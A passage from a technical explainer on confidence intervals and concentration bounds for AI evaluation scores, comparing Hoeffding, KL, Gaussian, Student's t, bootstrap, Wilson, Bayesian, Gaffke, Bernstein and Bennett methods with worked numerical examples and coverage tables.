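| 0/1, p = 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.107 | 0.65 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.58 |
| Ratings 1 to 5, equally likely | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Difference, ±1 with probability 0.25 each | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
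| Difference, ±1 with probability 0.05 each | 2 | 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.83 |

The uniform distribution belongs to the Beta family, whose densities on [0, 1] are proportional to x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1). Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, proved that the smallest proxy of a Beta score is at most 1/(4(α + β + 1)). The smallest proxy equals the variance only if α = β, which makes the distribution symmetric. Scores with α = 10 and β = 30 cluster around 0.25, and their effective range is at most 0.156. With 100 such scores, the half-width at 95% confidence is at most 0.021, compared with 0.136 from the range formula.

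Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, proved that the smallest variance proxy also equals the variance for N equally likely, equally spaced values. Ratings spread evenly over a 1–5 scale are one example. Their effective range is 2.83 instead of 4, so the half-width for 100 ratings falls from 0.543 to 0.384 points.

They also studied scores of −1, 0 and 1, the possible differences between two 0/1 scores. If −1 and 1 each have probability p, the smallest proxy equals the variance only when p is at least 1/6. This threshold follows from the condition on fourth powers, since the variance and the mean fourth power are both 2p, and 2p ≤ 3(2p)² exactly when p ≥ 1/6. For the smallest proxy to equal the variance, two equally accurate models must therefore disagree on at least a third of the questions. If they disagree on only a tenth,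 the variance is 0.1 but the smallest proxy is 0.170.

Atouani and colleagues give the smallest proxy as 2(p₂ − p₁)/ln(p₂/p₁) when −1 and 1 have different probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and 0 has probability at most 4√(p₁p₂). If only the first model is right on 25% of questions and only the second on 13%, the proxy is 0.3670, slightly above the variance of 0.3656.

Symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score's smallest proxy to equal its variance. The symmetric differences with p below 1/6 have a smallest proxy larger than their variance, and Arbel and colleagues constructed an asymmetric score with three possible values whose smallest proxy equals its variance.

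### Why rare events defeat a single effective range

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the evaluator scores harmful answers 1 and others 0. The variance of these scores is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if half the answers were harmful. The smallest valid variance proxy is 0.107, nearly eleven times the variance, which gives an effective range of 0.65. Using the variance itself as the proxy would incorrectly give 0.20.

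The true probability of five or more harmful answers among 100 is 0.0034. The range formula gives an upper bound of 0.73, the Kearns–Saul proxy gives 0.47, and the KL bound gives 0.016. Using the variance in place of a proxy would give 0.0003, less than a tenth of the true probability.

A proxy has to work for every λ, and different values of λ matter for different deviations. For five harmful answers in 100, the best λ in the KL bound is about 1.65, where the ratio 2K(λ)/λ² is only 0.018, not far above the variance. The ratio peaks at 0.107 when λ = 9.19, which is the best choice for bounding the chance of 99 harmful answers in 100. The smallest proxy therefore has to allow for an outcome that no evaluator expects, which makes it unnecessarily large for ordinary deviations. Bernstein's inequality, covered below, avoids this by adding a separate term for large deviations.

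### What the evaluator has to know

The KL bound requires only that the scores are independent and the ends of the scale are known. The proxies in the table require knowing the distribution, and estimating them from the scores removes the guarantee, just as using the observed range does. For example, if none of 100 answers is harmful, the Kearns–Saul formula gives a proxy of zero and an interval of zero width, while the KL bound gives an upper limit of 0.036.

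The Kearns–Saul proxy grows as p rises towards 0.5, so an evaluator who knows only that the rate is at most 5% can use the value for p = 0.05. This reduces the effective range from 1 to 0.78.

The KL bound also has a limitation, because it depends on the scores only through their average. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right has the same KL interval as one that earns exactly 0.95 on each. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, make the same criticism of Hoeffding's bounds, including the one that depends on the mean.

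When every score is 0 or 1, exact binomial probabilities give the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is narrower than the KL bound's. For 95 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 0.887 to 0.984. Its justification does not carry over directly to partial credit, because 0/1 scores have the largest moment generating function for their mean but not always the largest tail probabilities. For example, two scores that always equal 0.5 always add up to at least 1, but two tosses of a fair coin produce at least one head only 75% of the time. Bentkus proved that multiplying the binomial probability of reaching any whole-number total by e, about 2.72, gives a valid bound for fractional scores.

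In 2026, Vlassis and Thomas removed the need for such a factor by proving Norbert Gaffke's conjecture about a test for means. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof guarantees the coverage of an interval based on that test. For scores between 0 and 1, the method adds an artificial score of 0 to the sample and takes a weighted average of all n + 1 values. The weights are drawn uniformly at random from all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The lower confidence limit is the value that this random average falls below with probability δ/2. For the upper limit, the artificial score is 1, and the random average exceeds the limit with probability δ/2.

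Gaffke's interval is identical to the Clopper–Pearson interval when scores are 0 or 1, but it can be much narrower when scores are fractional. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared interval methods on scores of 0, ½ and 1. For samples of 30, Gaffke's intervals averaged 0.268 wide and Hoeffding's 0.470 over a grid of possible distributions. For 100 scores that all equal 0.95, Gaffke's interval runs from 0.916 to 0.952, while the KL interval runs from 0.868 to 0.989. Gaffke's interval still depends on the known ends of the scale, which supply its artificial scores. Its lower limit is further from 0.95 than its upper limit because an unseen score could be as low as 0 but no higher than 1.

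## What changes when the scores, or their average, are Gaussian?

A Gaussian score has the bell-shaped density exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)), so its mean μ and standard deviation σ determine its distribution. No rating or rubric grade is exactly Gaussian, because a Gaussian score can take any real value and these scales have a limited range. But averages of many independent scores are often nearly Gaussian. If an evaluator runs a benchmark five times and treats each run's average as one score, those five scores can be close to Gaussian even though every answer scored 0 or 1.

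If a score is known to be Gaussian, the interval can be shorter than those from the methods above, which must work for many possible distributions. Most evaluators who report intervals use this shorter one, but they disagree about how many scores it requires.

### The effective range of a Gaussian score

Write Y = X − μ for a Gaussian score's deviation from its mean. Its moment generating function is:

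E[exp(λY)] = ∫ exp(λy − y²/(2σ²)) dy / (σ√(2π))

Completing the square splits the exponent into two parts:

λy − y²/(2σ²) = λ²σ²/2 − (y − λσ²)²/(2σ²)

The first part does not depend on y. The second is the exponent of a Gaussian density with mean λσ², which integrates to 1. Therefore:

E[exp(λY)] = exp(λ²σ²/2)

The sub-Gaussian condition therefore holds with equality for every λ when s = σ, and the effective range is 2σ. Scarlett's lecture notes use this calculation to motivate the definition of a sub-Gaussian score.

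Gaussian scores have an infinite range, but only about two in a billion lie more than 6σ from the mean. Hoeffding's lemma assumes a finite range to limit how much reweighting by exp(λy) can increase the variance. Reweighting a Gaussian this way shifts its mean by λσ² but leaves its variance at σ², so no finite range is needed.

With an effective range of 2σ, the general formula gives a half-width of:

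ε = 2σ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) = 2.72σ/√n at 95% confidence

An average of n independent Gaussian scores is exactly Gaussian, with standard deviation σ/√n, so it lies within 1.96σ/√n of μ 95% of the time. The general method's 95% interval is 1.39 times as wide, so it needs 1.92 times as many scores to reach the same width. If σ is 0.5, a half-width of 0.05 takes 738 scores with the general method and 385 with the exact one. Both ratios fall as the error probability δ gets smaller.

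| δ | General half-width × √n/σ | Exact half-width × √n/σ | Ratio of widths | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 1.96 | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 3.26 | 2.58 | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| 0.001 | 3.90 | 3.29 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 0.000001 | 5.39 | 4.89 | 1.10 | 1.21 |

### What the exponential bound discards

Let Z be the average's distance from μ in units of σ/√n, so that Z is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Chernoff's method gives P(Z ≥ z) ≤ exp(−z²/2). The exact probability is the area under the Gaussian density φ above z, and substituting x = z + w in that integral gives:

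P(Z ≥ z) = exp(−z²/2) · ∫₀^∞ exp(−zw) φ(w) dw

The exponential bound replaces the integral with 1. Half of the area under φ lies above zero, so the integral cannot exceed 0.5, and the factor exp(−zw) makes it smaller still. At z = 1.96, the integral is 0.17, so the bound for both tails together is 0.293, although the true probability is 0.05. For the interval that extends 2.72σ/√n either side of the average, the bound on the probability of missing the true mean is 5%, but the true probability is only 0.7%.

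Replacing the integral with 0.5 instead of 1 reduces the half-width from 2.72σ/√n to 2.45σ/√n. For large z, the integral is close to 1/(z√(2π)). This shrinks much more slowly than exp(−z²/2), so the loss from replacing the integral with a constant matters less for very small error probabilities.

Hoeffding's interval has the same inefficiency even in its best case, 0/1 scores with a mean of 0.5, where the range of 1 equals 2σ. The average of many such scores is nearly Gaussian, so Hoeffding's interval is about 1.39 times as wide as it needs to be.

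### Unknown standard deviation

Evaluators rarely know σ, but they can estimate it with the sample standard deviation S:

S² = Σ(Xᵢ − average)² / (n − 1)

Simply putting S in place of σ gives an interval that misses too often, because S is sometimes much smaller than σ. In 1908 William Gosset, writing as "Student", studied the distribution of this ratio for Gaussian scores:

T = (average − μ) / (S/√n)

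The distribution depends on n but not on μ or σ, so its percentiles give an exact interval, average ± t·S/√n, where the multiplier t replaces 1.96. The table also shows the true coverage if the evaluator keeps 1.96.

| n | Multiplier t at 95% | Half-width | Coverage with 1.96 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.241 S | 87.8% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.715 S | 91.8% |
| 100 | 1.984 | 0.198 S | 94.7% |

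Suppose a model's average scores on five runs of a benchmark are 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. Their mean is 0.72 and S is 0.0158, so Student's t gives a half-width of 0.020, compared with 0.014 if the evaluator uses 1.96. This interval is for the model's mean score over repeated runs of the same questions and does not cover the error from the choice of questions. Engineers at the job site Indeed describe a similar use of Student's t by Blackwell and colleagues (2025), who wanted to predict a model's average performance on a benchmark.

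Student's t is exact only for Gaussian scores. For them, (n − 1)S²/σ² has the same distribution as a sum of n − 1 squared standard Gaussians, and S is independent of the average. No other distribution has this independence. In general, the covariance between the average and S² is μ₃/n, where μ₃ is the mean of (X − μ)³.

If most scores are low and a few are high, μ₃ is positive. Samples with too few of the high scores then have both a low average and a small S, so the interval tends to be shortest when the average is furthest below μ. A strong model with a few bad failures has a negative μ₃. Its interval tends to be shortest when the sample contains too few failures, which makes the model look both better and more consistent than it is. With 0/1 scores, the average alone determines S.

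### The central limit theorem and its error

Suppose the scores are independent and come from one distribution with finite variance. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of (average − μ)√n/σ approaches the standard Gaussian as n grows, even if the scores themselves are not Gaussian. This remains true with S in place of σ, by Slutsky's theorem. The coverage of the interval average ± 1.96 S/√n, known as the normal approximation, therefore approaches 95%.

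For scores with a moment generating function, its logarithm K(λ) shows how this happens. For small λ:

K(λ) = σ²λ²/2 + μ₃λ³/6 + …

Adding n independent deviations multiplies K by n, and dividing their sum by σ√n divides λ by σ√n. The logarithm for the rescaled average is therefore:

nK(λ/(σ√n)) = λ²/2 + (μ₃/σ³) λ³/(6√n) + …

The first term is the standard Gaussian distribution. The largest error term is proportional to the skewness of the scores, μ₃/σ³. It shrinks like 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of scores, n, halves it.

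In the early 1940s, Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen turned this rate into a bound for every n. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most x, then for every x:

|P((average − μ)√n/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C · E[|X − μ|³] / (σ³√n)

Irina Shevtsova proved in 2011 that the bound holds with C = 0.4748. For 0/1 scores with a mean of 0.5, the ratio E[|X − μ|³]/σ³ is 1, so the error with 100 scores is at most 0.0475. The error can occur at both ends of an interval, so the bound guarantees that average ± 1.96σ/√n covers the true mean at least 85.5% of the time, though the actual coverage is 94.3%.

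For scores that equal 1 only 1% of the time, the ratio is 9.85. With 100 such scores, the error limit is 0.468, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the limit to 0.01 takes 2,255 scores when the mean is 0.5 and about 219,000 when it is 0.01.

No general bound on the error of the Gaussian approximation can shrink faster than 1/√n, because averages of 0/1 scores move in steps. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the average is exactly 0.5 about 8% of the time, so the probability of an average of at most x jumps by about 0.08 at x = 0.5. The smooth curve Φ has no jump, so it is wrong by at least about 0.04 on one side of that point.

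An error of a few percentage points is tolerable when δ is 0.05 but not when δ is 0.001. In the earlier example of a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the true probability of five or more harmful answers among 100 is 0.0034. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.00003, less than a hundredth of that.

Two-sided intervals are more accurate than the 1/√n rate suggests. Skewness makes one tail of the average's distribution heavier than a Gaussian's and the other lighter, so the two errors partly cancel. If the scores have a smooth distribution, the coverage error shrinks like 1/n. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that squared skewness reduces the coverage of Student's t intervals, while a large kurtosis, which indicates heavy tails, increases it. The paper adds that the coverage of intervals that assume no particular distribution usually approaches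 the intended level from below.

### When the sample contains no rare scores

Suppose 99% of scores are 0 and 1% are 1, so the true mean is 0.01. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no 1s. When that happens, S is zero and the normal approximation's interval shrinks to the single point 0, which misses the true mean. The observed range failed in the same way in the earlier example of a judge that rarely gives a 1. The approximation improves with more scores, but slowly and unevenly.

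| Number of scores | Probability of only zeros | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.3% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 92.7% |

Coverage falls as the number of scores rises from 200 to 300 because of samples that contain exactly one 1. With 200 scores, such a sample gives an upper limit of 0.0148, which is above the true mean. With 300 scores, it gives an upper limit of 0.0099, just below the true mean, and 15% of samples are of this kind.

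The interval also misses mostly on one side. With 300 scores, it lies entirely below the true mean 19.8% of the time and entirely above it only 0.4% of the time. An evaluator who uses the normal approximation to measure rare harm will therefore understate the harm far more often than overstate it.

Making the rare scores larger doesn't change the coverage, but it makes each miss more serious. This can happen with costs and response times, because a few very long runs may account for much of the total.

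No fixed number of scores is enough for every distribution. If the rare score has probability p, the interval can cover the true mean at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the time, which approaches zero as p does. In Abraham's comparison of interval methods for scores of 0, ½ and 1, the lowest coverage of Student's t with 30 scores was 31.4%. This is the probability that a score with probability 1/80 appears at least once among 30. Because 1/80 is the smallest non-zero probability in Abraham's grid of distributions, a finer grid would have produced a lower figure.

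### How many scores does the normal approximation need?

Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem for any evaluation that has many questions and whose scores have a finite variance. Miller does not say how many questions are enough, but the paper's invented examples include results on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. Scores on a fixed scale always have a finite variance, so in practice the only conditions are that there are many questions and that they are independent. When questions come in related groups, Miller adjusts the standard error for the clustering.

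Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) take the opposite side in a position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but point out that many newer ones are much smaller because expert questions are expensive. Large benchmarks are also often divided into small parts. FrontierMath, for example, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

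To test the methods, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of 0/1 scores at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower with fewer questions.

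On real results from a 20-question test of tool use, the normal approximation produced some intervals that extended below 0 or above 1, and others that had zero width because a model got everything right or everything wrong.

The 92.5% figure averages over very different cases. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's interval contains the true accuracy about 94% of the time when that accuracy is 0.5, but only 63% of the time when it is 0.99. Indeed's engineers simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.70 and found almost no problem. With 200 inputs and five runs per input, the interval contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time. This result is consistent with the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, because 0.70 is far from either end of the scale.

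So the number of questions alone cannot settle the dispute. A hundred questions are plenty for a model that gets 70% right, but for a model that fails 1% of the time, coverage is still slightly too low with 1,000 questions, which produce ten failures on average. Bowyer and colleagues don't name an exact cut-off for this kind of reason. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse with large samples, so evaluators don't need to decide whether their sample is large enough.

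### The bootstrap

The bootstrap is a common alternative that appears to need no assumption about the distribution. The evaluator draws n scores from the sample with replacement, computes their average, and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages are the ends of the interval.

In the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals fell short of their intended coverage in much the same way as the normal approximation, although each used 10,000 resamples. More resampling cannot add scores missing from the sample. If all 100 observed scores are zero, every resample is also all zeros and the interval again has zero width. Even with Gaussian scores, bootstrap intervals are too short in small samples, because they in effect use S√((n − 1)/n) instead of S and do not allow for the error in S. With ten Gaussian scores, they are about 18% shorter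 than the exact interval from Student's t.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against it for fewer than 100 scores. In its simulations of 0/1 scores, with pass rates from 2% to 98%, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true pass rate 69.4% of the time with 15 scores and 91.4% with 100.

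Indeed's engineers would still choose the bootstrap if they had to pick one method for everything, because it also works for statistics with no simple standard error. For plain accuracy, they found no meaningful difference between the bootstrap and the normal approximation. With 200 inputs and five runs each, the bootstrap interval covered the true value 95.2% of the time, and its average width was 0.0592, compared with 0.0594 for the normal approximation.

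A variant called the bootstrap t corrects for skewness. It computes the ratio T in every resample and uses the percentiles of those ratios in place of Student's t percentiles. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* describes an earlier simulation with 3 to 20 scores, in which this variant came close to the intended coverage for six of seven continuous distributions. For the seventh, the highly skewed lognormal, coverage was about 90% with 20 scores.

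The bootstrap t is less suited to scores that take only a few values. If all the scores in a resample are equal, the resample's S is zero and the ratio is infinite. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, warns that the interval can then be infinitely long, even when the sample isn't tiny. BCa, another popular correction, gives shorter intervals, but their coverage tends to be far below the intended level in small samples. Owen proposes giving the observed scores random weights instead of resampling them, which avoids infinite intervals.

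### Alternatives for 0/1 scores

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two methods for a single model's accuracy. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, checks each candidate accuracy θ using the variance that θ implies, θ(1 − θ), instead of estimating the variance once from the sample. The interval contains every θ for which:

|average − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Solving this quadratic inequality gives a simple formula for the interval's endpoints. For 95 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.888 to 0.978, while the normal approximation gives 0.907 to 0.993. Like the KL interval, the Wilson interval extends further below the average of 0.95 than above it.

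They also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it with the results. After k correct answers out of n, the accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution.

These methods still work when a sample contains none of the rare scores. If none of 100 answers is harmful, the interval for the rate of harmful answers is 0 to 0.037 with the Wilson method, 0.0003 to 0.036 with the Bayesian method, and 0 to 0.036 with the Clopper–Pearson method.

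Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the three intervals that guarantees its coverage for every true rate. With a true rate of 1% and 100 answers, it covers the true rate 98.2% of the time, while the Wilson interval covers it 92.1% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the other two intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary on average, but an evaluator who has promised a finite-sample guarantee cannot use those two.

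Their main simulation also favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which makes the average coverage correct by construction. They therefore repeated the experiment with other distributions and with accuracies fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal approximation, but the intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples.

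### Alternatives for partial credit, ratings and differences

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals apply only to 0/1 scores. For fractional grades, Wilson's formula usually gives an interval that is too wide, as the 0/1 standard error does, and Clopper–Pearson's guarantee no longer applies.

Bowyer and colleagues do not test averages of fractional grades. They give a Bayesian interval for the F1 score, but compute that score from counts of true and false positives and negatives across the whole benchmark. They also compare two models on the same questions, where each difference is −1, 0 or 1. In these comparisons, they found that intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap again contained the true difference too rarely in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' results.

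*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends a simpler method for these differences, which Douglas Bonett and Robert Price devised. It adds two imaginary questions, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does, and then applies the normal approximation. In the paper's simulations, this method's coverage never fell below 91.7%, while the Bayesian method's fell to 89.0%.

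In the earlier example, only the first model was right on 20 of the 1,000 questions, and only the second was right on 10. Bonett and Price's method gives an interval from −0.001 to 0.021 for the difference in accuracy. The guaranteed interval from two KL bounds is about twice as wide, from −0.013 to 0.033.

The same paper tested intervals for ratings and for continuous scores between 0 and 1, including strongly skewed scores and scores that were 70% zeros. The table shows average coverage for nominal 95% intervals.

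| Scores and method | 15 scores | 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings 1 to 5, Student's t | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Ratings 1 to 5, ordinary bootstrap | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Continuous, Student's t | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Continuous, ordinary bootstrap | 86.2% | 94.0% |
| Continuous, logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% |

Student's t did well on ratings even with 15 scores, because the simulated ratings were rarely almost all equal. For continuous scores, its worst-case coverage was 37.6%, much lower than its average. In samples from real benchmark results with continuous scores, it covered the true mean 93.4% of the time with 15 scores and 96.6% with 100, so the artificial distributions were harder for it than those few benchmarks.

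The logit-t interval, which the paper recommends, applies Student's t to the log-odds of the average m, ln(m/(1 − m)), and converts the ends back to the original scale. This keeps the interval between 0 and 1 and lengthens the side towards the middle of the scale. For 30 scores with an average of 0.95 and a sample standard deviation of 0.12, Student's t gives 0.905 to 0.995 and logit-t gives 0.881 to 0.980. If all scores are equal, the method switches to Clopper–Pearson. In the simulations, the lowest coverage of logit-t for continuous scores was 90.4%, but nobody has proved that its coverage is at least that high for other distributions.

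Bayesian intervals also extend to partial credit. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) sort answers into a fixed set of grades and give each grade a weight. Their prior treats every set of grade probabilities as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary answer with each grade. They designed the method for repeated runs on a fixed set of questions, so their interval does not cover the error from choosing those questions. The same calculation works for separately drawn questions with one answer each.

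The choice of grades then affects the result. Suppose all 100 answers score zero. With grades of 0, ½ and 1, the estimated mean is 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.011. With eleven grades from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the ten imaginary answers above zero raise the estimate to 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.017. A true mean of 0.01 would be more than two standard deviations below the second estimate.

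An interval with guaranteed coverage for fractional scores doesn't depend on the prior in this way and need not be much wider. Ming and colleagues proved that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal approximation as the sample grows. In Abraham's comparison, Gaffke's interval was on average only 7% wider than Student's t interval for samples of 30 scores of 0, ½ or 1.

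## How much does a known small variance shorten the interval?

Sometimes an evaluator knows before collecting any scores that they will vary little. Bernstein's inequality turns this knowledge into a shorter interval with a finite-sample guarantee. If the scores are independent, their range is R and their variance is at most σ², the half-width and the number of scores are:

ε = √( 2σ² ln(2/δ) / n ) + R ln(2/δ) / (3n)

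n = ( 2σ²/ε² + 2R/(3ε) ) ln(2/δ)

Suppose scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.01, so their standard deviation is at most 0.1. At 95% confidence, 1,000 scores give a half-width of 0.0098, compared with 0.043 from the range formula. A half-width of 0.01 requires 984 scores instead of 18,445.

### Deriving Bernstein's inequality

Chernoff's method needs an upper limit on the moment generating function of the deviation Y = X − μ. Hoeffding's lemma supplies one that uses only the range. To bring in the variance, expand the exponential:

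exp(λY) = 1 + λY + λ²Y²/2 + λ³Y³/6 + …

The mean of Y is zero, so the second term vanishes on average, and the mean of Y² is at most σ². For the higher powers, Y is never larger than R in size, so Yᵏ is at most Rᵏ⁻²Y², and its mean is at most σ²Rᵏ⁻². The factorial k! is at least 2 × 3ᵏ⁻², because every factor after the 2 is at least 3. For positive λ, the k-th term therefore contributes at most (λ²σ²/2)(λR/3)ᵏ⁻². These limits form a geometric series, which has a finite sum if λ is below 3/R:

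E[exp(λY)] ≤ 1 + λ²σ² / (2(1 − λR/3)) ≤ exp( λ²σ² / (2(1 − λR/3)) )

The last step uses 1 + x ≤ exp(x). Without the factor 1 − λR/3, the resulting bound would be the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² as the variance proxy. The factor is close to 1 when λ is small, which is the case that matters for ordinary deviations.

Chernoff's method now gives:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −nλε + nλ²σ² / (2(1 − λR/3)) )

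Choosing λ = ε/(σ² + Rε/3) simplifies the right side:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −nε² / (2(σ² + Rε/3)) )

Doubling this for the two directions, setting it equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample-size formula. The λ used here is convenient but not quite the best. Seldin finds the best one, λ = a/(σ + Ra/3) with a = √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), which leads to the half-width at the start of this section. That half-width formula is slightly sharper, so it reaches 0.01 with 969 scores in the example instead of 984.

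Some sources give a second term twice as large, 2R ln(2/δ)/(3n). The lecture notes for UC San Diego's *MATH 281C* get it by solving the simpler bound for ε and then simplifying a square root. The resulting bound is valid, but it increases the half-width in the example from 0.0098 to 0.0110.

### Bennett's sharper form

In 1962 George Bennett published a tighter bound. It keeps the factorials that the derivation above replaced with powers of 3, so the series sums to an exponential:

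E[exp(λY)] ≤ exp( (σ²/R²)(exp(λR) − 1 − λR) )

The best choice is λ = ln(1 + Rε/σ²)/R, which gives Bennett's inequality:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −(nσ²/R²) · h(Rε/σ²) )

h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

Bernstein's inequality follows from Bennett's because h(u) is at least u²/(2(1 + u/3)). Replacing h(u) with this lower bound and setting u = Rε/σ² turns Bennett's exponent into Bernstein's. The lower bound holds because Bennett's limit on the moment generating function is no larger than Bernstein's at every λ, so its best exponent is at least as good.

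Bennett's half-width has no simple formula, but the sample size does:

n = R² ln(2/δ) / ( σ² h(Rε/σ²) )

In the example, u is 1 and the answer is 955 scores. The gain over Bernstein's 984 is small, but it grows with u. At u = 100, h(u) is 366, while Bernstein's substitute is 146. Values of u this large arise when the variance is tiny compared with the error the evaluator wants to rule out.

### How the two terms compare

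The first term of Bernstein's half-width is the range formula with R replaced by 2σ, the effective range of a Gaussian score. The second term allows for rare scores far from the mean, which can occur even when the variance is small.

The second term shrinks like 1/n and the first only like 1/√n. They are equal when:

n = R² ln(2/δ) / (18σ²)

With a range of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 20 scores. By 1,000 scores, the second term is only an eighth of the half-width. With a variance of 0.0001, the terms are equal at about 2,050 scores, so the second term is larger in most evaluations. The table shows the results for scores between 0 and 1 at 95% confidence.

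| Known limit on the variance | Half-width with 1,000 scores | Scores for a half-width of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None (range formula) | 0.0429 | 18,445 |
| 0.25 | 0.0442 | 18,691 |
| 0.09 | 0.0270 | 6,886 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 984 |
| 0.001 | 0.0039 | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 254 |

A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so a limit of 0.25 adds no information. The first term then equals the entire range formula, and the second term makes the interval slightly wider. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, describe Hoeffding's interval as assuming this worst-case variance.

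Bernstein's interval is shorter than Hoeffding's only if σ is less than R/2 − (R/3)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 100 scores between 0 and 1, the variance must be below 0.207. The scores of a model with 72% accuracy have a variance of 0.202, so knowing the variance reduces the half-width only from 0.136 to 0.134.

At the low-variance end of the table, lowering the variance further has less effect. Reducing it a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, cuts the required number of scores only from 984 to 254, because the second part of the sample-size formula adds 246 scores whatever the variance is.

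### Why the bound needs the range

Suppose an evaluator knows that the variance is at most 0.01 but ignores the range and uses only the first term of Bernstein's half-width. With 1,000 scores, that term is 0.0086. If the score is 10 for one answer in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, the true mean is 0.001 and the variance is just under 0.01. A single 10 among the 1,000 scores puts the average at least 0.009 above the true mean, so the interval misses it. At least one 10 appears 9.5% of the time, so the interval misses more often than the 5% the evaluator promised. With the correct range of 10, Bernstein's half-width is 0.021, and the interval covers the true mean even if two 10s appear.

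Smaller error probabilities make the problem worse. At δ = 0.001, the first term alone is 0.0123. If the score is 15 for one answer in 22,500 and 0 otherwise, the variance is still below 0.01, but the interval misses the true mean 4.3% of the time, more than forty times δ. Without a known range, the evaluator needs a much wider interval around the average or a different estimator, as a later section explains.

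Scores of 0 and 1 show the same behaviour when 1s are rare. *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (Kuszmaul, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors in the exponent. Let m be the expected number of 1s and t the excess over it. When t is smaller than m, the exponent grows like t²/m, as it would for a Gaussian. When t is well above m, the exponent grows only like t ln(t/m), so a bound with a Gaussian exponent would be false for large deviations, whatever constant it used. Bennett's h(u) is likewise close to u²/2 for small u and grows like u ln u for large u.

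### Bentkus's refinement

Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities both apply Markov's inequality to an exponential, which is wasteful even for Gaussian averages. Bentkus replaced the exponential with a square. To limit the chance that the deviations Y₁, …, Yₙ add up to u or more, choose a number x below u and measure how far the sum exceeds x, counting zero if it does not. Markov's inequality for the square of this excess gives:

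P(sum ≥ u) ≤ E[(excess over x)²] / (u − x)²

The evaluator uses the x that makes the right side smallest. The calculation is possible because the worst case is known. Among scores with variance at most σ² that never exceed their mean by more than b, the mean squared excess is largest for a score with two possible values, which deviates from its mean by b with probability σ²/(b² + σ²) and by −σ²/b otherwise.

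Bentkus proved that the resulting bound is at most e²/2, or about 3.7, times the actual tail probability for these two-valued scores, interpolated between their possible totals. Since the two-valued scores meet the assumptions, no valid bound could be more than 3.7 times smaller. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* that exponential bounds can exceed the actual tail probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

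The table shows the gain in the earlier example of a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time. It lists bounds on the probability of five or more harmful answers among 100, for an evaluator who knows that the variance is 0.0099 and that no score exceeds the mean by more than 0.99.

| Method | Bound on the probability |
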